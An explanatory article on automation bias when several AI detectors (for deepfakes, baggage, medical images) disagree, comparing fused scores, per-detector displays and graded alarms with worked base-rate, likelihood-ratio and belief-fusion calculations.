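# Automation bias when several AI detectors disagree

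## Automation bias, and what an analyst sees when detectors conflict

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking the evidence. It arises wherever people work with detectors, which are automated systems that report whether a target is present, such as a forgery in a video, a tumour in a scan, a weapon in a suitcase or an intrusion in a computer network. Psychologists first studied the bias in people using one such system, but many analysts now use several. TrueMedia's *Tools*, for instance, describes a platform at Georgetown University that pools the results of several AI detectors and adds a human check. Detectors can give opposite results for the same video, and researchers disagree about what the analyst should then see and do.

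### Two errors from the cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it by the errors people make when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An error of commission is acting on a wrong alarm or instruction, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

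*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

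Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average (about 65%), although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. They still did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid helped on the many events it announced correctly.

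Professional pilots were no less prone to the first kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots knew of five other indicators they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

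Too much trust does not explain the students' errors well. On average they judged the aid to be about 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so they were following a system that they underrated. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" suggests a cause, and so steers organisations towards training and new procedures that address only some of the causes. A second experiment in Skitka's report partly supports this warning. Explaining the two errors to students beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. Neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify each instruction reduced either kind of error.

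People also err by relying too little on automation. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) review work on alarm systems and report that in most studies people use the system too little, overriding good alarms and ending up less accurate than the system alone. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) finds that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI still comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. Automation bias is real, but its size depends on the task and the system.

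The students in the cockpit experiment had a perfect gauge, so checking was quick and always settled the question. An analyst looking at a suspicious video has no such gauge, and a second detector can't replace one because it can also be wrong.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose an analyst checks videos of which 1% are forgeries (the base rate). Detector A flags 90% of the forgeries (its hit rate) and 10% of the genuine videos (its false-alarm rate). For 10,000 videos, the counts are as follows.

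| | Forged | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raises an alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| A stays silent | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 alarms, 90 are correct, so a video that A flags has an 8.3% chance of being forged, even though A catches nine forgeries in ten. Genuine videos are so much more common that the tenth of them A wrongly flags outnumber the forgeries it catches.

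Most people find this surprising, and psychologists call the mistake base rate neglect. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the standard medical example of a mammogram with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease. Physicians asked for that figure often give the hit rate instead. An analyst who made the same mistake with detector A would take an alarm to mean a 90% chance of forgery.

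Most detectors compute a score for each video and raise an alarm if the score is high enough, so their hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on where the threshold is set. Lowering the threshold catches more forgeries but also flags more genuine videos. If a lower threshold took A's hit rate to 0.98 and its false-alarm rate to 0.3, A would miss only two forgeries in 10,000 videos, but it would raise 3,068 alarms, and only 3.2% of them would be right. Changing the threshold shifts the balance between misses and false alarms, but it doesn't change how well the scores separate forgeries from genuine videos, which depends on the detector's quality.

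Wiczorek and Meyer explain that designers of safety-critical systems often set low alarm thresholds because they fear a missed event more than a false alarm. The systems then react to the slightest deviation, and operators see one false alarm after another. Many operators begin to respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

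An analyst can follow detector A by acting when it raises an alarm and by moving on when it does not. Human-factors researchers call the first compliance and the second reliance, though "reliance" otherwise covers both. In principle, compliance should depend heavily on how many false alarms the detector raises, and reliance on how many targets it misses. If engineers cut A's false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 without changing its hit rate, the chance that a flagged video is a forgery would rise from 8.3% to about 48%. The chance that an unflagged video is a forgery would barely change, from 0.11% to 0.10%. A sensible analyst would then act on alarms far more readily and treat unflagged videos as before.

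People only partly separate their compliance with alarms from their reliance on all-clear signals. In a 2012 experiment reported in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3, as a stand-in for baggage screening, with a red or green cue before each image. When the researchers made the green cue less trustworthy, responses to the red cue stayed the same, as they should. But false alarms from the red cue reduced students' trust in the green cue. The green cue was correct 90% of the time in both groups, yet students relied on it when red cues were correct 95% of the time and ignored it altogether when red cues were correct 75% of the time.

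The researchers could not say why. People may notice failed alarms more, or they may fear a miss so much that any failure makes them cautious. The groups were small, and half of the images contained the target, far more than 1%. If the pattern holds at low base rates, it would be a problem for the video analyst, because most of A's alarms are false, while A is almost always right when it raises no alarm.

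### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance is following incorrect automated advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Neither measure is enough on its own, since a person can avoid all over-reliance by ignoring the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, therefore links good reliance to discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

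Automation bias is hard to measure. Von Felten and colleagues record each person's answer before showing the advice, and count over-reliance only when someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one. When the person already agreed with the system, nobody can tell whether they relied on it or reached the same view independently. Many experiments show the advice from the start, so their rates of "following" include some of these coincidental agreements.

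Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 non-professionals who had bought or assessed used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI system gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. One group saw only this overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. The second group was more accurate, at 66.9% against 61.8%.

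The second group did better mostly because it agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was right three times in four. It followed right advice more often than the first group, 77.4% of the time against 67.8%, but it also followed wrong advice more often, 64.6% against 56.2%. The gap between the two rates, a crude measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, was 11.6 points in the first group and 12.8 in the second. Anyone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75% and beaten both groups. With an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the same increases in agreement would have lowered accuracy by about a point.

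People can get better at judging when to follow an AI, though. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow a system from how well they judge when to follow it, and applies this distinction to an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan. Information about the AI's accuracy helped participants identify the cases where it was more likely to be right than they were, and helped more than heatmap explanations did. However, the AI outperformed the participants so consistently that they could add little.

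### When a second detector disagrees

The video analyst now has a second detector, B. Detector A flags a video and B does not flag it. A's alarm alone meant an 8.3% chance of forgery. The lack of an alarm from B should lower that figure, by an amount that depends on how good B is and on whether the two detectors tend to fail on the same videos.

With A alone, an analyst could follow the machine in only one way for any given video. When A raises an alarm and B stays silent, the analyst follows one of the detectors whether they escalate the video or clear it. They must weigh their willingness to respond to A's alarm against their willingness to trust B's silence, and the student experiment with coloured cues suggests that people do not weigh those two consistently even for a single system. The old labels also fit less well, since an analyst who clears a forgery because B was silent has made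 an error of omission with a correct alarm on the screen.

Conflicts of this kind are common among the tools that journalists use. For NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 45 images connected with the Iran war through five detectors. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* counts any score of 50% or more as an alarm, and reports that at least one detector gave a different result from the others on 35 of the images. However, a third of the images were real photographs with light AI retouching, and people don't agree on whether such pictures count as AI-generated. Individual detectors flagged between 27% and 93% of these retouched photographs.

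In NewsGuard's test, false-alarm rates on 15 untouched photographs ranged from zero to 40%. Sightengine raised no false alarms but caught only five of 15 heavily altered images, which is how a detector with a high threshold behaves. Thresholds can't explain every difference, because ScamAI raised more false alarms than AI or Not and also caught fewer of the altered images. The samples were small, and NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each tool. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools and found a more regular split. Forensic tools caught most fakes but flagged many genuine images, and AI classifiers did the opposite.

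Analysts sometimes have to settle a conflict between detectors by other means. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025), by a technologist at the human rights group WITNESS, describes a picture of a wounded Ukrainian soldier that pro-Russian accounts had spread. Several detection tools gave conflicting results, and the analysts resolved the case by tracing related accounts, comparing similar images and using other forms of image analysis.

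Automation bias may lead an analyst with less time to rely on a favourite detector, whichever detector agrees with them, or the majority. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult two AI systems. After one system confirmed their wrong answer, teams went on to reject correct advice 64.5% of the time. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants often revised their answers to match a consensus of AI advisers.

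An analyst may also follow the detector that gives the most alarming result. Blachez and colleagues describe social media users who shared a single score of 96.9% from the detector Hive as proof that a genuine video of Israel's prime minister was fake. Many of those users had political reasons to want it to be fake, so the case illustrates the influence of a single high score but doesn't measure it. When software combines the outputs of several detectors into one fused score, the analyst again has a single result to follow and can't see any conflict between the detectors.

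There are three main views on what to give an analyst when detectors disagree. The first favours a fused score, because a formula can weigh several imperfect outputs more consistently than a person can. The second favours showing each detector's output separately, because a merged number hides conflict that might have prompted the analyst to re-examine the evidence. The third is that organisations should decide in advance how to handle conflicts, such as with a further test or a second reader, so that the outcome does not depend on which output the analyst believes.

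## The case for giving analysts one combined score

Supporters of a combined score argue that weighing one detector against another is arithmetic that people do badly. If detector A flags a video and detector B does not, an analyst needs both detectors' hit rates and false-alarm rates, the base rate, and a way to combine these five numbers. Software can do this the same way for every video. The analyst can then start from a score that reflects both detectors and spend the time saved on examining the video.

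### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The calculation uses likelihood ratios. A detector's output has a likelihood ratio of 9 if it is nine times as probable for a forgery as for a genuine video. Detector A has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so its alarm has a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and its silence has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Suppose detector B is weaker, with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Its alarm then has a ratio of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and its silence has a ratio of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

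Now suppose the detectors err independently, so B is equally likely to miss a forgery whether or not A misses it, and equally likely to flag a genuine video whether or not A flags it. The chance that A flags a video and B doesn't is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if the video is forged and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if it is genuine. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3.375, which equals A's ratio of 9 times B's ratio of 0.375, because the likelihood ratios of independent detectors multiply.

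The base rate enters as odds. If 1% of videos are forgeries, there is one forgery for every 99 genuine videos, and the rule is:

odds of forgery = (1/99) × A's likelihood ratio × B's likelihood ratio

If A flags a video and B does not, the odds of forgery are 3.375 to 99, or a 3.3% chance. The table gives all four combinations for 10,000 videos.

| Detectors that alarm | Combined likelihood ratio | Forged | Genuine | Chance of forgery |
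|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 31.5 | 63 | 198 | 24% |
| A only | 3.375 | 27 | 792 | 3.3% |
| B only | 0.39 | 7 | 1,782 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 0.04 | 3 | 7,128 | 0.04% |

The detectors disagree in two of these rows, but a video that only A flags is about eight times as likely to be forged as one that only B flags. A video that only B flags is less likely to be forged than one picked at random, because the lack of a flag from A is stronger evidence than a flag from B. Few people would guess this from a screen with one red light and one green light.

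Combining the detectors helps when time is short. If a team can closely examine only 261 videos and picks the 261 that both detectors flag, it will find 63 forgeries. If it instead picked 261 of detector A's alarms at random, it would find about 22.

Combining two detectors badly can be worse than using one alone. Suppose the team has time for 1,080 videos and ranks them by the number of alarms. It examines the 261 videos with two alarms, then picks 819 at random from the 2,608 with one alarm, and finds about 74 forgeries. If it had ignored B and examined the 1,080 videos that A flagged, it would have found 90.

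The same rule works for detectors that report scores instead of verdicts, except that each score has its own likelihood ratio. A score just over the alarm threshold is weaker evidence than a very high one, and a formula can use that difference.

### The ideal observer

Researchers who study how people combine evidence compare them with an ideal observer, an imaginary decision-maker who uses all the information in the sources. They usually measure performance by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance in standard deviations between a detector's average score for targets and its average score for harmless cases. A d′ of zero means the scores can't separate the two. Moving the alarm threshold doesn't change d′. If each detector's scores for targets and for harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, A's hit rate and false-alarm rate correspond to a d′ of 2.56, and B's to 1.37.

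Several weak sources can add up to a strong one. *A Detection Theory Analysis of Visual Display Performance* (Mabry, 1987) gives an example of gauges that read 0.85 higher on average when a signal is present, with a standard deviation of 1, so each gauge has a d′ of 0.85. Adding the readings of 16 such gauges makes the difference 16 times as large but the standard deviation only four times as large, because independent errors partly cancel, so together the gauges have a d′ of 3.4. In general, d′ grows with the square root of the number of equally good, independent sources.

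When two sources differ in quality, the ideal observer's d′ is the square root of d′₁² + d′₂². Foyle's *Sensor Fusion Display Evaluation Using Information Integration Models in Enhanced/Synthetic Vision Applications* uses this formula as a benchmark for cockpit displays. For detectors A and B, it gives a d′ of 2.90. The observer can reach that figure only by weighting each detector's score in proportion to its d′, so A counts for almost twice as much as B.

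These gains shrink if the sources make the same mistakes. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, adapted a model of hearing, in which a listener picks up a sound through several partly correlated channels, to describe a group of detectors. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, sets out their equation for the best d′ that m detectors can achieve together:

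d′² = m × V / (1 − r) + m × M² / (1 + r(m − 1))

Here M is the average of the detectors' individual d′ values, V is the variance of those values, and r is the correlation between the random errors of any two detectors. If all the detectors are equally good, V is zero and only the second term remains. Nine independent detectors with a d′ of 1 each would have a combined d′ of 3. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the combined d′ would be only 1.73, and adding more detectors of the same kind could not raise it above 2. Hays gives the extreme case of two engine gauges that always show the same reading, so the second gives the crew no additional information.

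A correlation of 0.5 between detectors A and B would remove almost all the benefit of combining them. The ideal d′ would be 2.565, compared with 2.563 for A alone. An ideal observer would then give B almost no weight, but an analyst who sees both verdicts cannot tell that B is redundant.

### How people weigh several sources

Experiments on visual displays show that people tend to weight sources more equally than they should. Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) showed observers nine display elements at once, some more reliable than others, and asked whether the whole set represented a signal or only noise. The observers gave the reliable elements only slightly more weight. They did best when each element's brightness indicated its reliability. Hays, whom Sorkin supervised, views this work more favourably, as evidence that trained people can weight sources by quality if they have a cue.

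The number of sources also affects how well people combine them. In *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, Elvers briefly showed observers three, six, nine or fifteen gauges that differed in how well they separated signal from noise. With three gauges, the observers gave more weight to the better ones, though the effect was small compared with the ideal. With six or more, they weighted all the gauges equally. In Mabry's experiment, which used up to 16 elements, performance improved as elements were added but then levelled off. When the elements were numbers instead of gauges, only a few near the centre influenced people's answers, and the same could happen with a display that lists detector scores in a table.

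A second source can make people less accurate if they give both sources equal weight. In an experiment that Foyle describes, four people looked for a target using two sensor displays. The researchers adjusted the image quality until each person detected 72% of targets, after a correction for guessing. In ten of the 18 combinations of image quality, people did better with both displays than with either one alone. But when one display was so poor that people would have detected only about 30% of targets with it alone, the other had to be good enough for 80% or 90% alone for them to reach 72% with both. In those cases, people would have done better to ignore the poor display. Foyle found that the results fit a model in which people always gave the two displays equal weight.

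How much this matters for detectors depends on how much they differ in quality. If an analyst gave equal weight to the scores of A and B, the combined d′ would be 2.78, below the ideal 2.90 but above the 2.56 of A alone. For two independent detectors, equal weighting does worse than the better detector alone only if the weaker one's d′ is less than about 41% of the stronger one's. The loss is greater when the analyst sees only verdicts and counts alarms, as in the example of the team with time for 1,080 videos.

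The laboratory tasks also put people under more time pressure than many analysts face. Mabry's displays lasted half a second at most. Hays cites earlier work in which Sorkin and colleagues concluded that people can weight several visual elements appropriately if they have enough time. In Hays's own experiment, eight students looked at sets of nine gauges for about a third of a second, alone or in groups of various sizes, and each group discussed what its members had seen before giving one answer. The groups gave more weight to the opinions of members who had more reliable information. Groups of two came fairly close to ideal performance, but larger groups fell further short.

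People can therefore take account of reliability when there are few sources, or when they have time and the display shows which source is better. Many analysts lack these advantages. A tool that shows five percentages side by side rarely indicates which ones deserve more weight, and the analyst may never learn whether earlier verdicts were right.

### Which probability to show

A fused score also has to be in a form the analyst can use. The relevant experiments gave people only one automated system, so they test whether people use a probability well, not whether they prefer a fused score to separate outputs.

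In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three ways of describing a detector's reliability. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while checking drone photographs for a person. They could see only one task at a time, and an automated detector called out "Danger" when it found someone. The researchers told one group the detector's hit rate and the share of harmless cases it correctly left alone. They told another group the detector's predictive values, which are the chance that a threat is present after an alarm and the chance that none is present after silence. They told a third group only how often the detector was right overall. Every student used both a weaker and a stronger version of the detector.

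The groups differed most in how they responded when a detector stayed silent. When the weaker detector was silent, there was no threat 92% of the time. Students who knew this figure accepted the silence without checking in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall accuracy and 38% for those who knew the hit rate. Students who knew the hit rate also had the lowest combined scores on the two tasks. They detected threats about as accurately as the others but lost points on the joystick task because they kept switching away to check. The kind of figure students knew did not significantly affect how they responded to alarms.

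These results support the fused score in one important respect. The formula produces a predictive value, whereas developers usually publish hit rates and false-alarm rates, which leave the analyst to finish the calculation. However, Du and colleagues did not tell any of the students the base rate, which was 30%, so those who knew only the hit rate could not have worked out the right answer. They also treat following silence about 92% of the time as close to optimal, but the best amount of checking depends on how serious a miss is.

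### Alarms graded by probability

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a simpler way to convey a probability: a likelihood alarm with three or more levels, such as green for normal, yellow for a possible problem and red for a probable one. Designers can keep a low threshold for the first warning, so the system misses little, and still show people which warnings to take seriously.

People respond differently to different alarm levels. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared a two-level alarm with a three-level one while participants also worked on another task. In the two-level system, 43% of alarms were correct, and people responded to about 70% of them. The three-level system divided the same kind of alerts into red alarms, of which 88% were correct, and yellow warnings, of which 29% were correct. People responded to 99% of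 the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. Trust and performance were higher with three levels, and performance was best when people could also check the raw data. Checking slowed the other task with the two-level alarm but not with the three-level one.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a follow-up by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, found that a fourth level reduced errors further. In the study, 44 students decided whether to repair containers in a simulated chemical plant, using only the alarm. All three alarm systems were equally good at separating faulty containers from sound ones, and each issued 68 alerts per 100 containers. The students responded as follows.

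| System | Alert level | Alerts that were correct | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with two. But the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not fall significantly, and in security work, misses are usually the more serious error.

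The extra levels may not have caused the improvement. Students with the four-level system almost always ignored yellow, so they may have treated it as a two-level alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding such an alarm. Both it and the four-level alarm gave a higher joint d′ for person and machine than the low-threshold alarm did. The high-threshold alarm also led to the fewest misses of any system, even though the alarm itself missed more targets than the others. The likely reason is that people respond more often to an alarm that is usually right. If so, a fused score could help simply by making alarms more trustworthy, and analysts might not need to see the exact probability.

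Other studies found that extra alert levels gave no benefit or did harm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots used a traffic-conflict alert while performing a tracking task, and three levels were no better than two. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), the effect of extra levels depended on the aid's accuracy. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30% of the images. Each student had an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In one set of 100 images the aid reported only "Danger" or "Safe", and in another it could also report "Warning" or "Possible safe" for less certain cases.

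With the two-level aid, students achieved a higher d′ than the aid alone, by about 70% with the least reliable aid and 11% with the most reliable. The four-level aid made no significant difference at 70% or 80% reliability, but at 90% the students' d′ dropped to 1.87, well below the 2.56 the aid would have achieved alone. Zhou suggests that the intermediate messages add little when a system is nearly always right, and give people more chances to become confused. Students with the 70% aid wanted more information, even if it slowed them down, while those with the 90% aid were willing to let it remove "safe" images before they looked.

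This is thin evidence for a design rule. Each level of reliability had only six students, and Zhou recruited 21 people but explains the exclusion of only one. The study also used verbal labels, which hid large differences in risk. At 90% reliability, "Possible safe" meant a 22% chance that the bag contained a forbidden item, while "Safe" meant less than 2%. A percentage might have worked better. Still, the result counts against assuming that more detailed probabilities always help, and it suggests that people can worsen a good system's results by second-guessing it.

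### Calibration, base rates and correlations

The formula gives the right answer only if its inputs are right, and the base rate is often the least reliable input. If 1% of videos are forged, an alarm from A and silence from B mean a 3.3% chance of forgery. If readers send in only videos they already find suspicious, and 10% of those are forged, the same outputs mean a 27% chance. If the software screens every upload to a platform, and 0.1% are forged, the chance is 0.3%. A vendor who builds a single base rate into the software will therefore mislead some customers, even if the detectors work equally well for all of them.

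The detectors must also be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the videos scored at 80% are forgeries. Many commercial scores can't be read this way, as Hive's score of 96.9% for a genuine video suggests. Calibration can also fail when forgers change their methods. If a new video generator cut A's hit rate from 0.9 to 0.5, the lack of an alarm from A would be much weaker evidence that a video was genuine. The chance of forgery when only B alarms would rise from 0.4% to 1.9%, but software using the old figures would still report 0.4%.

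Correlations are the hardest input to measure. Suppose that B wrongly flags every genuine video that A wrongly flags, along with some others, while both detectors keep the same hit rates and false-alarm rates. Two alarms would then mean a 6% chance of forgery instead of 24%, because in every 10,000 videos, 990 genuine ones would set off both detectors. Testing each detector on its own can't reveal this. An organisation has to run all its detectors on the same videos and find out which ones were forged. Five detectors can produce 32 combinations of verdicts, some of which will hardly ever occur among the known forgeries.

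Supporters of fusion can reply that an analyst who weighs the outputs without a formula needs the same information and usually has less of it. A formula's assumptions are written down, so an organisation can compare past scores with what the videos turned out to be, then correct the base rate or drop a redundant detector. An analyst's habits of judgement are much harder to find and correct. But this reply depends on someone keeping records of the scores and outcomes, because an analyst who sees only "3.3%" cannot tell that two detectors disagreed, let alone that one of them has stopped working.

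## The case for showing what each detector said

Supporters of a per-detector display, which shows each detector's output with or without a fused score, think the main fault of fusion is that it can hide disagreement between detectors. An analyst can learn something about the video or the detectors from a disagreement, but a fused score can look the same whether or not the detectors disagree.

### Two videos with the same score

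Suppose four detectors each give a video a 0.70 chance of being forged. For another video, three detectors give 0.93 and the fourth gives 0.01. The average is 0.70 for both videos.

The likelihood-ratio rule, which multiplies the odds, separates the videos no better. If half of all videos are forged and each detector is calibrated for that base rate, the odds from each score equal its likelihood ratio. A score of 0.70 gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and multiplying the odds from four such scores gives 29.6, a 97% chance of forgery. A score of 0.93 gives odds of 13.3, and multiplying the odds from three of them gives about 2,345. The fourth detector's odds of 0.01/0.99 reduce this to 23.7, a 96% chance.

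If every detector works as expected and they all err independently, the two videos are about equally likely to be forged, and the analyst loses nothing from fusion. But the result for the divided detectors depends much more heavily on those assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Four scores of 0.70 | Three of 0.93 and one of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All four detectors work and err independently | 97% | 96% |
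| The fourth detector is broken, so its score means nothing | 93% | 99.96% |
| The first three detectors always make the same mistakes, so they count as one | 84% | 12% |

The video with four mild scores is probably forged in every case. The other video is either almost certainly forged or probably genuine, depending on which detectors are at fault. An analyst who sees the second video's four scores knows to investigate which detectors are at fault. They might discover that the fourth tool can't handle the file, or that one company supplied the technology behind the other three.

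Software that learns how to combine its inputs can hide even more. Mishra and colleagues cite research finding that AI models that take in several kinds of data, such as pictures and text, often depend on whichever kind is easiest to learn from. Some do worse than a model that uses only the best kind. A fused score could likewise come almost entirely from one detector, and the analyst could not tell.

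### Zadeh's example

Some fusion formulas can produce a confident answer that none of the sources supports. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known example in 1979 to criticize Dempster's rule. The rule is part of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, which engineers often use to merge sensor readings.

In the theory, each source divides a total belief of 1 among the possible answers. It can also assign some belief to "any of these", which expresses ignorance. To combine two sources, the rule multiplies the first source's belief in each answer by the second source's belief in each answer. It discards the products for pairs of answers that contradict each other, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

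combined belief in C = (sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) for all pairs A and B that overlap in exactly C) / (1 − K)

Here m₁(A) is the first source's belief in A, m₂(B) is the second source's belief in B, and K is the sum of the discarded products.

Zadeh imagined two equally reliable doctors who examine the same patient. One gives 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. The rule treats the four pairs of diagnoses as follows.

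| | Concussion (0.99) | Meningitis (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour (0.99) | 0.9801, discarded | 0.0099, discarded |
| Meningitis (0.01) | 0.0099, discarded | 0.0001, kept |

K is 0.9999, so the rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes meningitis certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given meningitis one chance in a million. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory of fusion, treats this insensitivity to the doctors' figures as a further fault.

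The same thing could happen with image detectors that choose between several labels. If one gives 0.99 to "fully AI-generated" and 0.01 to "lightly retouched", while another gives 0.99 to "untouched" and 0.01 to "lightly retouched", the rule gives 100% to "lightly retouched". With only two labels, forged and genuine, there is no third label to favor. But if one detector reports a 99% chance that the image is forged and the other reports a 99% chance that it is genuine, the rule gives 50%, the same result as when both detectors report 50%.

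A reasonable defence of Dempster's rule is that its arithmetic is sound and the doctors were wrong to assign beliefs of zero. Each doctor gave zero belief to the other's main diagnosis, which ruled it out and left only meningitis. If each had moved just 0.01 of belief from their main diagnosis to "any of these", the rule would have given 49% each to tumour and concussion and only 1.5% to meningitis. *DSmT* criticises one defender of the rule, Haenni, for solving a modified version of the example without answering Zadeh's original.

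Allowing for doubt is the right modification for detectors because no detector can completely rule out a forgery. But many tools report only a percentage, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so software that merges these percentages has to guess how much doubt to add.

### Formulas that report conflict

Fusion researchers have tried to fix the problem while keeping the combined result. A simple remedy is to report K, as a measure of conflict, next to the answer. In Zadeh's example, a K of 0.9999 would warn any user who looked at it. Philippe Smets built this idea into his transferable belief model, which omits the scaling step so that the conflicting 0.9999 stays visible and isn't assigned to any diagnosis.

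*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that users have no theory for predicting when they can trust the rule's result. The rule's conflict term, K, is also a poor measure of disagreement, because two detectors that both report 50% have a K of 0.5 even though their outputs are identical.

Another remedy is to trust sources less when they conflict. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, describe a method that does this. It measures the conflict between two sources as:

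conflict = (half the sum of the differences between their probabilities) × (1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two sources' uncertainties, meaning the amount of belief each leaves unassigned. The conflict is large only if both uncertainties are low and the sources' answers are far apart, so two detectors that both report 50% have no conflict. The method then multiplies each source's beliefs by one minus its conflict with each of the other sources, counts the belief this removes as uncertainty, and averages the results.

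The doctors in Zadeh's example have a conflict of 0.99, so the method keeps 1% of each doctor's belief. It gives about 0.005 to tumour, 0.005 to concussion and 0.99 to uncertainty. Ordinary averaging would give 49.5% to each of the two main diagnoses and nothing to uncertainty.

The method also separates the two videos that had the same average score. If the detectors leave no belief unassigned, the video with four scores of 0.70 keeps its score and has an uncertainty of zero. The video with three scores of 0.93 and one of 0.01 has an uncertainty of 94%. That figure depends on how heavily the method penalizes conflict between detectors, and a milder setting that Bezirganyan and colleagues also use would reduce it to 45%.

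A more serious weakness is that the method favors the majority. The lone detector conflicts with three others, so it keeps 0.05% of its belief, while each of the other three keeps 8%. If a shared flaw makes those three wrong, the method has discounted the one detector that was right.

Bezirganyan and colleagues tested their method on five datasets in which each item had several kinds of input. They created conflicts by replacing one input with one from an item of a different class, then checked whether the uncertainty rose. On one dataset, altered items always had higher uncertainty than unaltered ones. On two others, a randomly chosen altered item had higher uncertainty than an unaltered one 80% and 71% of the time. On the last two, the figures were 57% and 53%, little better than guessing. The method did poorly where some inputs were already uncertain, because replacing an input then created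 little measurable conflict.

The method had almost no effect on how often the final answer was right, so it can warn an analyst about a conflict but doesn't resolve it. Adding such a warning to a fused score would address much of the complaint that fusion hides conflict, but the analyst would still need the separate outputs to find out which detectors disagree and why.

### Keeping minority answers

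Some designers would show every answer. *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) applies this idea to medical diagnosis. Its demonstration system sends a written description of a patient to more than 30 language models and sorts the suggested diagnoses into three groups. Primary diagnoses come from at least 30% of the models, alternatives from 10% to 29%, and minority diagnoses from fewer than 10%. The doctor sees all three groups, which models suggested each diagnosis, and what is known about those models' training.

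A model with an unusual training history may detect something the others miss. In an invented case, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin has chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. Four models suggest four different diagnoses, and only a model trained on regional data suggests familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease. A system that showed only the most popular answer would have hidden this possibility from the doctor.

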